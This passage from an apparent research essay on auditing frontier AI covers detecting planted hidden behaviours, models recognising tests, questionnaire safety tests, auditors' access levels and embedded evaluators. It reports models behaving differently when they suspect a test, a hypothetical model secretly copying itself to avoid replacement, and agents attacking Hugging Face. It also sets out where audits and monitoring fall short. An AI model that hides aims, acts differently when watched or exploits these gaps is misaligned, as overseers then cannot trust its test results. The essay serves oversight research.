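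Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because planting a quirk tends to leave traces that look out of place, such as a concept that is active inside the model but appears nowhere in the conversation. By their account, a natural behaviour is more often a response to something in the prompt, so an auditor looking for anomalies won't find one. Shenoy and colleagues also found that their adapter revealed two behaviours in 22% and 26% of replies when they planted the behaviours after training the adapter, but in only 8% to 10% when the behaviours were there from the start.

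The success rates could also be too pessimistic, because some planted behaviours may be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that only seven of 13 AuditBench models passed a check of whether they showed their planted behaviour. To pass, a model had to show it in more than half of its replies to relevant prompts, and clearly more often than an unmodified model. The check apparently used the smaller models in the collection, while the success rates in the table are for the larger ones, so it's unclear how much weak behaviours affect those rates.

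AuditBench also doesn't test whether an agent can tell if a model has a hidden behaviour at all, which is what auditors usually have to decide. Every model had a planted behaviour, and the agent searched on that basis and always named ten candidates, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often it would report a hidden behaviour in a harmless model. Suppose an auditor gives a model a 10% chance of having a hidden aim and can check all ten candidates perfectly. If she used a tool that finds 58% of such aims and it found nothing, her estimate would fall to 4.5% (0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9)). If the aim was as hard to find as those in the most difficult group, her estimate would fall only to 8%.

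### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models by showing them 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the interaction seemed to serve a practical purpose or to measure performance. A transcript's score was the share of answers that classified it as a test.

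The main result is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model tested scored highest. The study does not include more recent models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which may well do better.

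Some of this apparent ability to tell tests from real use may come from the mix of transcripts. Agents work with tools in 44% of the real transcripts but only 24% of the tests, so a model that labeled every chat a test and all agent work real would score about 0.60. The models also rated real transcripts written by Claude as more realistic than those written by other models, so the choice of transcripts affects the scores.

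The benchmark measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they do so unprompted or act on that recognition. Auditors can look for remarks about tests in a model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six open-weight models in the study distinguished tests from real use somewhere in their internal activity.

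### What recognition does to a test result

Suppose a model misbehaves in 8% of situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of an auditor's tests, she will measure a rate of 1.6%. If the next model is just as dangerous but recognises 95% of the tests, she will measure 0.4% and may conclude that the company has made the model safer. Running more tests of the same kind would make her estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

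*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Google DeepMind researchers, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0%. When Anthropic's researchers altered the model's internal activity to partly suppress its recognition of tests, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

This is strong evidence that 0% was misleading, but 8% may not be the true rate either. It could be too low, because the researchers only partly suppressed recognition. It could also be too high, because altering internal activity can have side effects, as it did when AuditBench's models confessed to faults they didn't have.

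A model that recognises a test doesn't always change its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they stated that they were in a test. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A high score on EvalDetectBench is therefore a reason to doubt a test result, but doesn't show that the result is wrong.

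A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or worse because it expects no real harm to follow, as may have happened in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise. An auditor who knows only that the model recognised the test can't tell whether the result makes the model look safer or less safe than it is.

*A Calibrated Instrument* also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities, calls for tests that still work when a model can recognise them.

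Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does, makes tests more realistic, but the earlier replies in them usually come from a different model than the one being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that these replies affected how much a transcript looked like a test even after the model under study had rewritten up to nine of the latest messages. This could be a particular problem for outsiders, who may have to use conversations with another company's model.

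### When the test is a questionnaire

A test can also mislead because it is too unlike real use, even if the model doesn't recognise it as a test. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (March 2026) made this argument about a common type of safety test in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*. These tests describe a situation in a few sentences and ask a model what it would do, often with a fixed list of answers.

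In one example, a questionnaire tells a model that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would, yes or no. An agent in that position would instead see a stream of lunch plans, office gossip, policy documents and one cheerful email about a new version. It would have to work out that the email meant its replacement, think of copying itself without being offered the option, and carry this out with its tools over many steps.

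Inferring the agent's behaviour from the questionnaire assumes that the model's answers carry over to what it does with tools and memory, and that it behaves similarly across the situations it will meet. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the first assumption is strong and lacks support, because an agent's inputs, possible actions, interactions and internal processing all differ from those of a model answering a question.

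One reply is that a questionnaire doesn't have to resemble real life to be useful. Personality questionnaires can measure extraversion if people's answers correlate with how they behave. The same could be true of models, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that this is an open empirical question and that their evidence is preliminary. But whoever uses the questionnaire ought to show that the correlation exists. There is some reason to doubt it, since forecasts based on public chats were far less accurate for failures closely tied to agents. Until someone measures the correlation, an auditor should treat questionnaire answers as evidence about what a model says it would do.

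### Which of these questions auditors can answer

The question of why a model acted has to be judged in two parts, one about its response to the prompt and one about its training or internal workings, because auditors learn much more about the first than the second by editing the prompt.

| Question | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What in the prompt led it to do that? | Answerable | An auditor who has the full prompt and can rerun the model can test possible causes, though erratic behaviour may have no clear one |
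| What inside the model or in its training led it to do that? | Open | Written reasoning is incomplete, models' accounts of themselves are unreliable, and interpretability tools rarely identify causes |
| Does it have aims we have not seen? | Open | Tools find some planted aims, but miss many and probably do worse on natural ones, so a search that finds nothing can't rule them out |
| Would it behave this way if it did not suspect a test? | Partly answerable | Companies can compare tests with real use for common behaviour, but nobody can reliably correct a result for rare or dangerous actions |

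## Questions that depend on access to the company's systems and records

An outside auditor may never find out which safety filter a chatbot was using on a given date, even with excellent testing tools, if the company won't share the settings file that records it. An engineer at the company could probably look it up in minutes.

Auditors need access to the company's systems and records to learn which version of the model is running and with which safeguards, what has changed since the last audit, how the company uses the model internally, and whether the company left out bad results. When they can't answer these questions, it is usually because the company refused access or records are missing, and only sometimes because they lack a method.

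### What it would take to answer them

Auditors need to know the running model's instructions and filters as well as its name. Brundage and colleagues add less visible settings, such as the rules that decide which model handles a request and the features that adapt replies to each user.

An auditor who can't see these settings can still compare the model she audited with the live product. Suppose the audited model begins its reply to a harmless prompt with "Sure" 60% of the time, and the live product does so 45% of the time. If she sends the prompt about 170 times to each, she has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. She would know that something differs, but not what. She would also miss a filter the company relaxed only for some users or at certain times of day.

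Even if the company kept a dated log of every change to the model and let an auditor read it, the auditor would still have to decide which changes matter. Brundage and colleagues note that there is no agreement on how large a change in a model's abilities should trigger a new audit.

Auditors can't tell from the public product how a company uses its models internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A company may also lack the records auditors need. If it can't account for all its computing power, it may not know everything its models are doing.

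An auditor can check whether a company left bad results out of its report by comparing the report with the test logs. Suppose the company ran 200 tests and omitted five bad results. If the logs are complete and she checks 20 tests at random, she has a 41% chance of catching at least one omission. If she checks 100, the chance is 97%. But if someone deleted the five tests from the logs, she wouldn't find the omissions even by checking every entry.

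### Types of access

With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to a model and sees its outputs, as any user can. With white-box access, she can examine the model's weights and internal activity. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, company teams may have white-box access, trusted outside auditors typically get grey-box, and independent researchers and users have black-box.

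In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much auditors benefit from deeper access. They trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied each network's depth of access to a model, number of queries and size.

The value of access depended on the task. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access in estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Deeper access was decisive in catching a developer who had substituted the model's response to a different input. Internal activity from a single layer gave most of the benefit in detecting lies by four large language models.

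An auditor can therefore sometimes make up for limited access with more queries or computing power, so she can ask for these if a company refuses to give her fuller access to its model. But the models in the first two tasks were small classifiers, and none of the experiments involved company records. A copy of the weights wouldn't show her which filter was running or which test results the company omitted. She would need logs, documents and interviews with staff.

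### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which cover access to both the models and the organisation. At higher levels, auditors see more and rely less on trust. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and estimated cost | What the auditor sees | What she still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Most of what the company tells her, including that staff follow the written policies |
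| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't deceiving her |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; any system, decision or relevant employee | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
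| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and surprise inspections by separate teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-1 achievable in January 2026. They expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of that year if companies and auditors agreed on methods and on ways to protect trade secrets.

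They don't consider the top two levels feasible yet. An AAL-3 auditor would have to track a company's computing power well enough to notice a large undisclosed training run, which is technically hard. The auditor would also need white-box access to every model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, also from January, reports that no outside evaluator had yet piloted such access on a closed model.

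AAL-4 is meant to withstand a company that is trying hard to cheat. It would require logs that nobody can alter without being detected and proof that the chips can be trusted, both reliable enough to verify compliance with an arms control treaty. Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

The paper's account of what auditors can detect at each level rests on reasoning and comparisons with other industries. A better test would be to hide bad results in a set of records and count how many auditors find them. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and might benefit from demand for deeper audits.

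The matches below between the paper's levels and auditors' questions are an inference from what its contributors expect each level to detect. They don't appear in the paper, and another reader might place some questions differently.

| Question | Lowest level that could answer it | Why a lower level falls short |
|---|---|---|
| How does this version behave with its filters off? | AAL-1 | The public can't switch the filters off |
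| Is the audited version the one now in use, with the same safeguards? | AAL-2 | An AAL-1 auditor mostly has the company's word |
| Did the company follow its own rules for this release? | AAL-2 | She needs decision records and staff from several departments |
| Did the company leave out bad results that are in its logs? | AAL-2 | She needs the test logs |
| What has changed in any of the company's systems since the audit? | AAL-3 | AAL-2 monitoring covers only some systems and changes |
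| Does the company use models internally that it hasn't mentioned? | AAL-3 | An AAL-2 auditor may see only disclosed systems |
| Did the company falsify its records or hide a small system? | AAL-4 | Skilled deception could defeat AAL-3 monitoring |

### What public documents answer

Companies publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best existing provision for each criterion would have scored 54%.

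The standard is demanding, so the individual scores are more informative than the totals. All 12 companies scored 0% for committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. An auditor who reads a favourable report therefore can't rely on the company's framework as assurance that the company hasn't suppressed an unfavourable one. Seven companies scored 10% or less for saying how often they would retest what a model can do.

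Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, which can be better or worse than what companies actually do. For example, xAI had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which companies usually report them. Frameworks also change, and Anthropic published a new version of its framework in February 2026, after the scoring ended.

The latest edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from 2025, scores companies on what they disclose more generally. The 13 companies averaged 41 points out of 100, down 17 from the year before. Some of the fall may be due to the researchers making several criteria stricter and adding companies, but some of it reflects real changes in disclosure. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google published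 its report for Gemini 2.5 significantly late.

IBM's score of 95 shows that much fuller disclosure is possible. Five of the large developers placed in the middle. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests that major companies want to avoid ranking very low but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

Public notices answer some questions about versions. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, it published new test results and said it was using the same safeguards as before. It ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because most use is at that setting, and the capability tests at the highest. The safety scores therefore don't measure how the model behaves when it reasons for longer.

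The law fills few of these gaps. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks that cover internal use, but they have to report only narrowly defined "critical safety incidents". According to Goyal and colleagues, the attack on Hugging Face didn't trigger the reporting requirement.

### Proposals for monitoring systems in use

Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company about as often as it changes, so that findings stay current. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as safety culture, once or twice a year. They would also review each major release, training run or incident, and use software to monitor filters and the model's behaviour continuously.

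Vadlamani and colleagues treat monitoring as a statistical problem. An auditor sets a limit, for instance that fewer than one reply in 1,000 may be unsafe, and keeps estimating from live use the probability that the system has broken it. She needs a method designed for repeated checks, because repeating an ordinary test makes a false alarm more likely. If she ran a test at the 5% significance level every day for 30 days on a system that was exactly at the limit, and the days were independent, she would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^30).

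She would also need a definition of "unsafe". Fairness auditors can sometimes take theirs from regulations, such as the US four-fifths rule, which compares how often different groups are selected. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that safety is much less well defined. The correct label for a reply may also arrive late or never, and someone has to check any AI that does the monitoring.

Both proposals depend on data that the company holds. An outsider could send the same 500 prompts every hour and watch for changes, but she would see only what the product does for her own account. The company could also recognise her account and treat it differently. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, which ran more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road.

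### Why companies limit access

Companies have good reasons to be careful about granting access. Thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two leading AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues, and anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without its safeguards. User conversations contain private information, and export controls may forbid showing some material to foreign nationals. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information would help malicious actors, and that details of training and computing power are commercially sensitive.

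Even black-box access carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people used it to extract a model's training data or train a copy of the model.

Companies planning a merger share confidential files through "clean rooms", where a separate team can study the files but has no part in decisions that could exploit them. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI auditors, such as working on site, using monitored laptops or giving each auditor only part of the material. An AI could also summarise records too sensitive to show, but the auditor would have to check how reliable the summaries were.

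The auditor's tests also need protection, because a company that sees them can train its model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure environments that also keep the company from watching the audit. Engineers have tried one such system with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small models that weren't in use.

This conflicts with what some companies apparently want. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that the measures under discussion include having company employees observe evaluators at work. Another would stop evaluators from working inside two companies at once, so that they can't carry secrets to a rival. That seems reasonable, but it would further strain a small pool of experts.

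Trade secrets can also be evidence about risk. A training method may be both commercially valuable and the reason a model deceives people, and letting an auditor inspect it in a clean room would not settle what the auditor may publish. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should count it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. This would at least discourage companies from refusing.

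### How far practice has moved since January 2026

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access, but the best-connected ones now have considerably more. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR used this access to assess the risks from AI agents working inside the four companies, which shows that companies can let outsiders study internal use if they choose to.

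Outsiders have also checked what a company leaves out of public reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) draws on a version of an Anthropic risk report that includes five passages the public can't read, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR could judge whether those passages mattered, but it couldn't rule out that Anthropic had a bad result it had not shared with METR.

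In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company, roughly the same access as employees. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose what access they had. Both companies had publicly endorsed editorial independence, but Reuters reported in October that they had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

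Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the groups in its own pilot (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The review could help answer whether OpenAI's own results are sound.

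NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) points out that the OpenAI pilot appears much more restrictive than the promised employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and the choice of evaluators but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months studying whether models undermine their developers' control during training, testing and internal use. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Apollo's head of research complained in early December that OpenAI had reduced this to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls that a mischaracterisation. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, but they know about the disagreement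 partly because Apollo had negotiated the right to publicly explain the limits of its work.

These arrangements go beyond AAL-1 in some respects, because evaluators can work on site for months and study models before release. None clearly amounts to a full AAL-2 audit, which would also cover the company's wider practices. The arrangements involve a handful of evaluators at a few companies, and most auditors still have access to little more than the public product.

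### Which of these questions auditors can answer

The verdicts are for outside auditors, since company staff can often look up the answers.

| Question | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which version is running, with which safeguards? | Partly answerable | Comparing replies can reveal a different model, but the auditor needs the company's records to confirm the filters and settings |
| What has changed since the audit? | Partly answerable | Public notices and repeated tests reveal some large changes, but not small ones or ones that affect only some users |
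| How is it used inside the company? | Partly answerable | A few evaluators have studied internal use with permission, but they depend on what the company discloses |
| Did the company leave out bad results? | Open | Most auditors can't see the test logs, and those who can have no reliable way to detect results missing from them |

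## How a study of auditors' questions could be run

No auditor has rated the 25 questions on the provisional list, and most of the questions come from two investigations of hacking incidents. Researchers could make a better list by studying auditors the way Liang and colleagues studied developers who write prompts. Auditors are harder to study because there are fewer of them and much of their work is confidential.

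### Whom to recruit

Researchers usually find auditors through people they already know. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) describes recruiting 35 practitioners from 24 organisations this way. The range of employers was good, but nine of the 35, all government staff, apparently took part in a single group interview, where one confident colleague can steer everyone else's answers. A better study would start from a list of organisations, invite a few people from each and interview them separately.

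About 30 people would be a reasonable number for collecting questions, with six from each of five kinds of organisation.

| Kind of organisation | Questions the others may not ask | Main way to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' safety teams, with their contractors | Training, internal use, other incidents | Notes taken on site |
| Independent evaluators | Whether the company's records are complete | Requests they send to companies |
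| Commercial assurance firms | Whether a company meets a standard | Requests and interviews |
| Government testers | Security threats, behaviour before release | Mock audits and notes taken on site |
| Universities, newsrooms and civil society groups | Harms visible from outside | Observation at work |

A question that comes up in one session in twenty has a 21% chance of not coming up in any of thirty sessions, so the people who later rate the list of questions should be able to add to it.

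The rating survey needs more people. Liang and colleagues sent 1,231 invitations to a panel of developers and got 67 completed replies, about 5%. If there were 400 auditors in the world, that rate would produce about 20 replies. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues got more replies for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) by recruiting through a conference on safe and ethical AI. They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, without paying them. But 71% of those surveyed worked in academia and only 32 did mainly technical research, so recruiting only through a conference would probably miss most government testers and company red-teamers. Researchers would have to approach them through their employers.

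### Collecting questions without collecting secrets

An observer can record what an auditor wanted to know without recording what she found. Suppose an auditor inside a company asks, "Did Tuesday's update switch off the filter for the nerve agent prompts?" The observer writes, "Was the safeguard active during the test?" and adds that the auditor asked an engineer and had no reply by the end of the session. The observer leaves out the company, the hazard, the date and the answer. The auditor reads the note before it leaves the building and can strike out anything that still reveals too much.

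Because the observer generalises the auditors' questions on the spot, nobody can later check the notes against the original wording. A second researcher with the same clearance should therefore take notes independently on some of the sessions.

Nolan (2018) worked under stricter rules than these. *Ethnographic Research in the U.S. Intelligence Community* describes how Nolan, then a CIA analyst, interviewed 20 analysts at the National Counterterrorism Center. The centre banned recording equipment, so Nolan took notes by hand and got exact quotations only if people repeated themselves or waited for the notes to catch up. Interviewees consented orally to keep their names off paper, and the centre's deputy director gave written permission for the project. Settling these ethical requirements added months to the work.

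The review before publication caused more trouble. CIA reviewers deleted the word "eight" from a sentence about how many hours Nolan's polygraph test lasted, although they had approved it in 2015. They restored it two days later, after Nolan queried the changes. RAND, a US research organisation, also interviewed intelligence analysts for the government, and its report was "long delayed in the clearance process". A study of auditors should therefore settle the terms of any review before it starts. The terms might allow a company 30 days to remove trade secrets and dangerous details, but not let it remove a question because it is embarrassing. The researchers should also publish how many questions each company removed.

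Where observers aren't welcome, researchers could instead hold short interviews at the end of a working day. Information-seeking is often studied in medicine, which is also a confidential profession. *Information‐seeking behaviour of primary care clinicians in Singapore at the point‐of‐care* reports on interviews with 45 doctors and nurses about the questions that had come up in their last clinical session. Each interview took no more than 20 minutes. Twenty-nine of the clinicians had had questions, and eight had left some unanswered during the consultation. Four of those eight found answers afterwards, so researchers studying auditors should check again a week later before counting a question as abandoned.

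People also tend to describe their work as tidier than it is. To reduce this, *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) built its 22 interviews around datasets and articles the interviewees had published. This works well for academics, but a government tester may have published nothing.

Mock audits avoid most of the secrecy. The researchers invent a company, have actors play its staff, and give the auditor a folder of documents, a log with a gap in it and a model with a planted problem. Some of the actors answer questions freely and others refuse. Nothing is confidential, so the researchers can film everything and give the same audit to a government tester and a journalist. They also know the right answers, so unlike Ko's observers at Microsoft, they can count how often an auditor accepts a wrong one.

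However, a mock audit of an invented company will prompt only the questions its inventors built into it. Researchers should use mock audits to supplement observations of real audits, and note which source each question came from.

### Using audit logs and incident reports

The requests that outside auditors send to companies are probably the best documents to study. Each request is already close to a question, and the company's reply, or lack of one, shows whether it answered fully, answered in part, refused or ignored the request. The researchers should also ask auditors what they decided not to request.

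Other logs are harder to use because they may show what an auditor did, such as searching 1,000 transcripts for the word "password", but not why. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about a deployed system's failures and operating conditions may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the beginning. The same is true of an auditor's reasons, so researchers should agree with the audit team in advance that auditors will write one line with each search saying what they want to find out.

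Two people should independently read the incident reports and mark every passage where the investigators say what they wanted to know, including anything they failed to establish. They should count these questions separately from those observed in working sessions. The two counts aren't comparable, because a report may cover months of work and leave most of it out.

### What to ask the people who rate the questions

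If the researchers end up with 40 questions and 60 auditors each rate 20 of them, each question gets an average of 30 ratings. The researchers should pick each auditor's 20 at random from the whole list, because Microsoft's themed blocks may have led people to compare a question only with others like it.

For each question, the survey would ask:

- In how many of your last three audits did you need to know this?
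- How important is an answer? The choices are Essential ("I couldn't sign my report without it"), Worthwhile, Unimportant, Unwise and "I don't understand".
- The last time you needed an answer, did you get one you would rely on?
- If not, was it because there was no tool, you couldn't use the tool, nobody had kept the records, the company refused or nobody knows a method?

Every respondent should answer the question about frequency, including those who rarely do that kind of audit. Otherwise, specialised needs can look almost universal, as a few did in Liang's survey. Anyone who chooses "Unwise" should also explain why.

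### Deciding what counts as answerable

Before anyone tests a tool, a panel of auditors should write down what evidence would be good enough for a particular decision. Take the question of whether a chatbot's safety filter is active in its phone app. The panel might specify:

- The decision is whether to state that a measured refusal rate applies to the app.
- The auditor has only the public product, 5,000 queries and two days.
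- The tool must detect a missing filter in at least 18 of 20 cases and report one wrongly in no more than one case in 20.

The rule should include the limit on queries because Goyal and colleagues found that more queries can sometimes make up for less access. The question is answerable if a tool passes, partly answerable if a tool passes only for some kinds of filter, and open if no tool passes for any kind. Researchers should state the access they assumed when they report the verdict.

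### Testing tools on known cases

A feature list, like the one Liang and colleagues compiled, shows only what a tool is meant to do. To find out whether it works, researchers have to try it on cases where they already know the answer. For the filter question, they could set up 40 copies of a chatbot and leave the filter off in 20, without telling the tester which ones.

Forty copies would be enough to expose a poor tool, but the results for a good one would be uncertain. A tool that raises no false alarms in 20 normal cases could still have a false alarm rate of up to 14% (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). If a wrong accusation would be serious, the researchers would need more cases.

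The cases also have to match the question. The AI agent that Sheshadri and colleagues tested did slightly worse on average when it had summaries from the automated auditor Petri. But it identified one planted behaviour, deferring to users, in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and 17 without them. It identified another, related to animal welfare, in 37 runs with them and 60 without. A researcher who looked only at the average would wrongly dismiss Petri for questions about deferring to users.

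Sheshadri and colleagues used 12 of their 56 models to develop tools. A fair test of a tool should use only cases its makers haven't seen, include models with nothing wrong with them, and have someone else operate the tool.

Researchers can build known cases for some questions by hiding bad results in invented company records, or by training a model to have a known flaw and asking what caused its behaviour. But nobody can build a known case for "What have we not tested?", because whoever built it would already have thought of the answer, so that question would have to stay open.

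### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 30 auditors rate each of three questions, and the researchers then test the tools available to an outside auditor. The figures in this table are invented.

| Question | Essential ratings | 95% margin | Result of tool tests | Priority for new work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the known attack still work after the fix? | 24 of 30 (80%) | 14 points | Answerable | None |
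| Did the company leave out bad results? | 18 of 30 (60%) | 18 points | Open | First |
| Has the testing tool changed since the last audit? | 6 of 30 (20%) | 14 points | Open | Second |

The attack question has the most votes, but auditors can already answer it. The question about omitted results has the second most votes and remains unanswered, so it's the most pressing unmet need. Few people consider the last question essential, so it can wait, although toolmakers might be able to resolve it with little effort by publishing dated lists of changes.

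With an 18-point margin, the true share for the question about omitted results could be anywhere from about 42% to 78%. Its 40-point lead over the last question is still too large to be luck, because the margin for that gap is about 23 points. If the last question had scored 50%, the lead would be only 10 points, and the researchers should put both questions in the same group. With 30 raters, they should publish two or three groups instead of exact ranks, and mark any question that a couple of votes could move to another group.

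The total can also hide a disagreement between groups of raters. Suppose the raters were 15 outside auditors and 15 company staff, and 14 of the auditors (93%) but only four of the staff (27%) chose Essential for the question about omitted results. Company staff can often open the test logs themselves, so the question might be minor for them and the biggest gap for outsiders. The researchers should publish both figures.

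### Whether auditors know what to ask

One objection is that auditors can't ask about harms they haven't imagined. Nolan found an everyday example of this problem at the CIA. During construction work, staff were supposed to leave their car keys on the left rear tyre so that a valet could move the car. A new analyst, who didn't suspect there was such a rule and so couldn't have asked about it, took the keys to work and blocked in a senior official. Similarly, an outside auditor who doesn't know that a company has a second safety filter can't ask whether it was on.

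Researchers can't establish that a catalogue of auditors' questions is complete, but they can reduce the gaps by including people with different knowledge, such as former company engineers, fraud specialists and users who have reported failures. They can also plant a problem in a mock audit and see whether anyone asks the question that would reveal it. If ten auditors all miss it, that question belongs in the catalogue. This test is a weak remedy, though, because it covers only problems the researchers have already imagined.

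The next objection is that people's questions depend on the tools they have. People will ask about replies if they have only a chat window, and about transcripts if they can search them. AI suggestions have a similar effect. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, 33 of the 71 students used only attacks that an agent had written, and one of the others said, "I started to write my own prompts that followed a similar style".

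Liang and colleagues asked developers to imagine a magical system that had recorded every prompt and output perfectly, and to say what they would ask it. Researchers could similarly ask auditors to imagine a perfect record of everything a model had done, or a company whose staff had to answer every question truthfully. Each scenario would influence the questions in its own way, so different auditors should get different scenarios. Mock audits would also let researchers measure how a tool affects auditors' questions, by giving it to half of the participants and comparing the two sets of questions.

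A third problem is that neither frequency nor votes measure risk. A rarely asked question, such as whether a test is cut off from the internet, can be critical. The researchers could ask a separate panel of specialists how much harm a wrong answer might do, and keep any question where that harm could be catastrophic on the priority list, however few votes it gets. This would work as long as nobody treats the votes as a ranking of dangers. The specialists would be guessing too, but readers could see their guesses separately from the votes.

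### Whether the field is too small and moves too fast

Small groups of experts can be studied. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 15 red-teamers from companies and universities, after two earlier interviews that the researchers used to develop their questions. They asked both groups the same questions so that they could compare the answers. A small population also slightly reduces sampling error. If only 200 people do this work and 30 of them, chosen at random, rate a question, the margin of error for a 60% share is about 16 points, compared with 18 for a very large population.

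Connections between auditors are a bigger problem. Colleagues discuss their work, so five raters from one organisation provide less information than five from different ones. If the 30 raters came from six organisations, five from each, and the correlation between colleagues' answers was 0.2, they would provide about as much information as 17 independent raters (30 / (1 + 4 × 0.2)), and the margin of error would rise to about 24 points. Researchers could limit each organisation to two or three raters, but then they might not find 30.

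Who agrees to take part could also skew the sample. Bo and colleagues found that technical researchers tend to value research on people less than others in the field do. If they are also less likely to answer surveys, the sample would have too few of the people who test the most capable models. A small study can still find the questions that many auditors share and the largest differences in importance, but it can't produce a reliable ranking for each kind of auditor.

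Another worry is that the list would age quickly. The best evidence against this is that the broad themes hardly changed between Microsoft's surveys and the replication by Huijgens and colleagues. Liang and colleagues also expect developers' needs to last as long as people decide what software should do and check whether it does it. The question "Which version did we test?", for example, will probably still matter in 2030.

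AI auditing is changing much faster than software engineering did in the 2010s, and a verdict that no tool can answer a question could be wrong within months. Researchers should publish the questions without waiting for the tool tests. Each verdict should carry the date and the versions tested, and a small panel could update the ratings every year. These measures work well for the broad questions but poorly for the verdicts, some of which will be out of date before anyone can read them if a company's review takes a year.

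### Whether publishing the gaps would help the wrong people

A list of what auditors can't detect could help an attacker or a company that wants to hide something. For example, if a study showed that auditors never notice when a company relaxes a filter for only some users, a dishonest company would know it could do this undetected.

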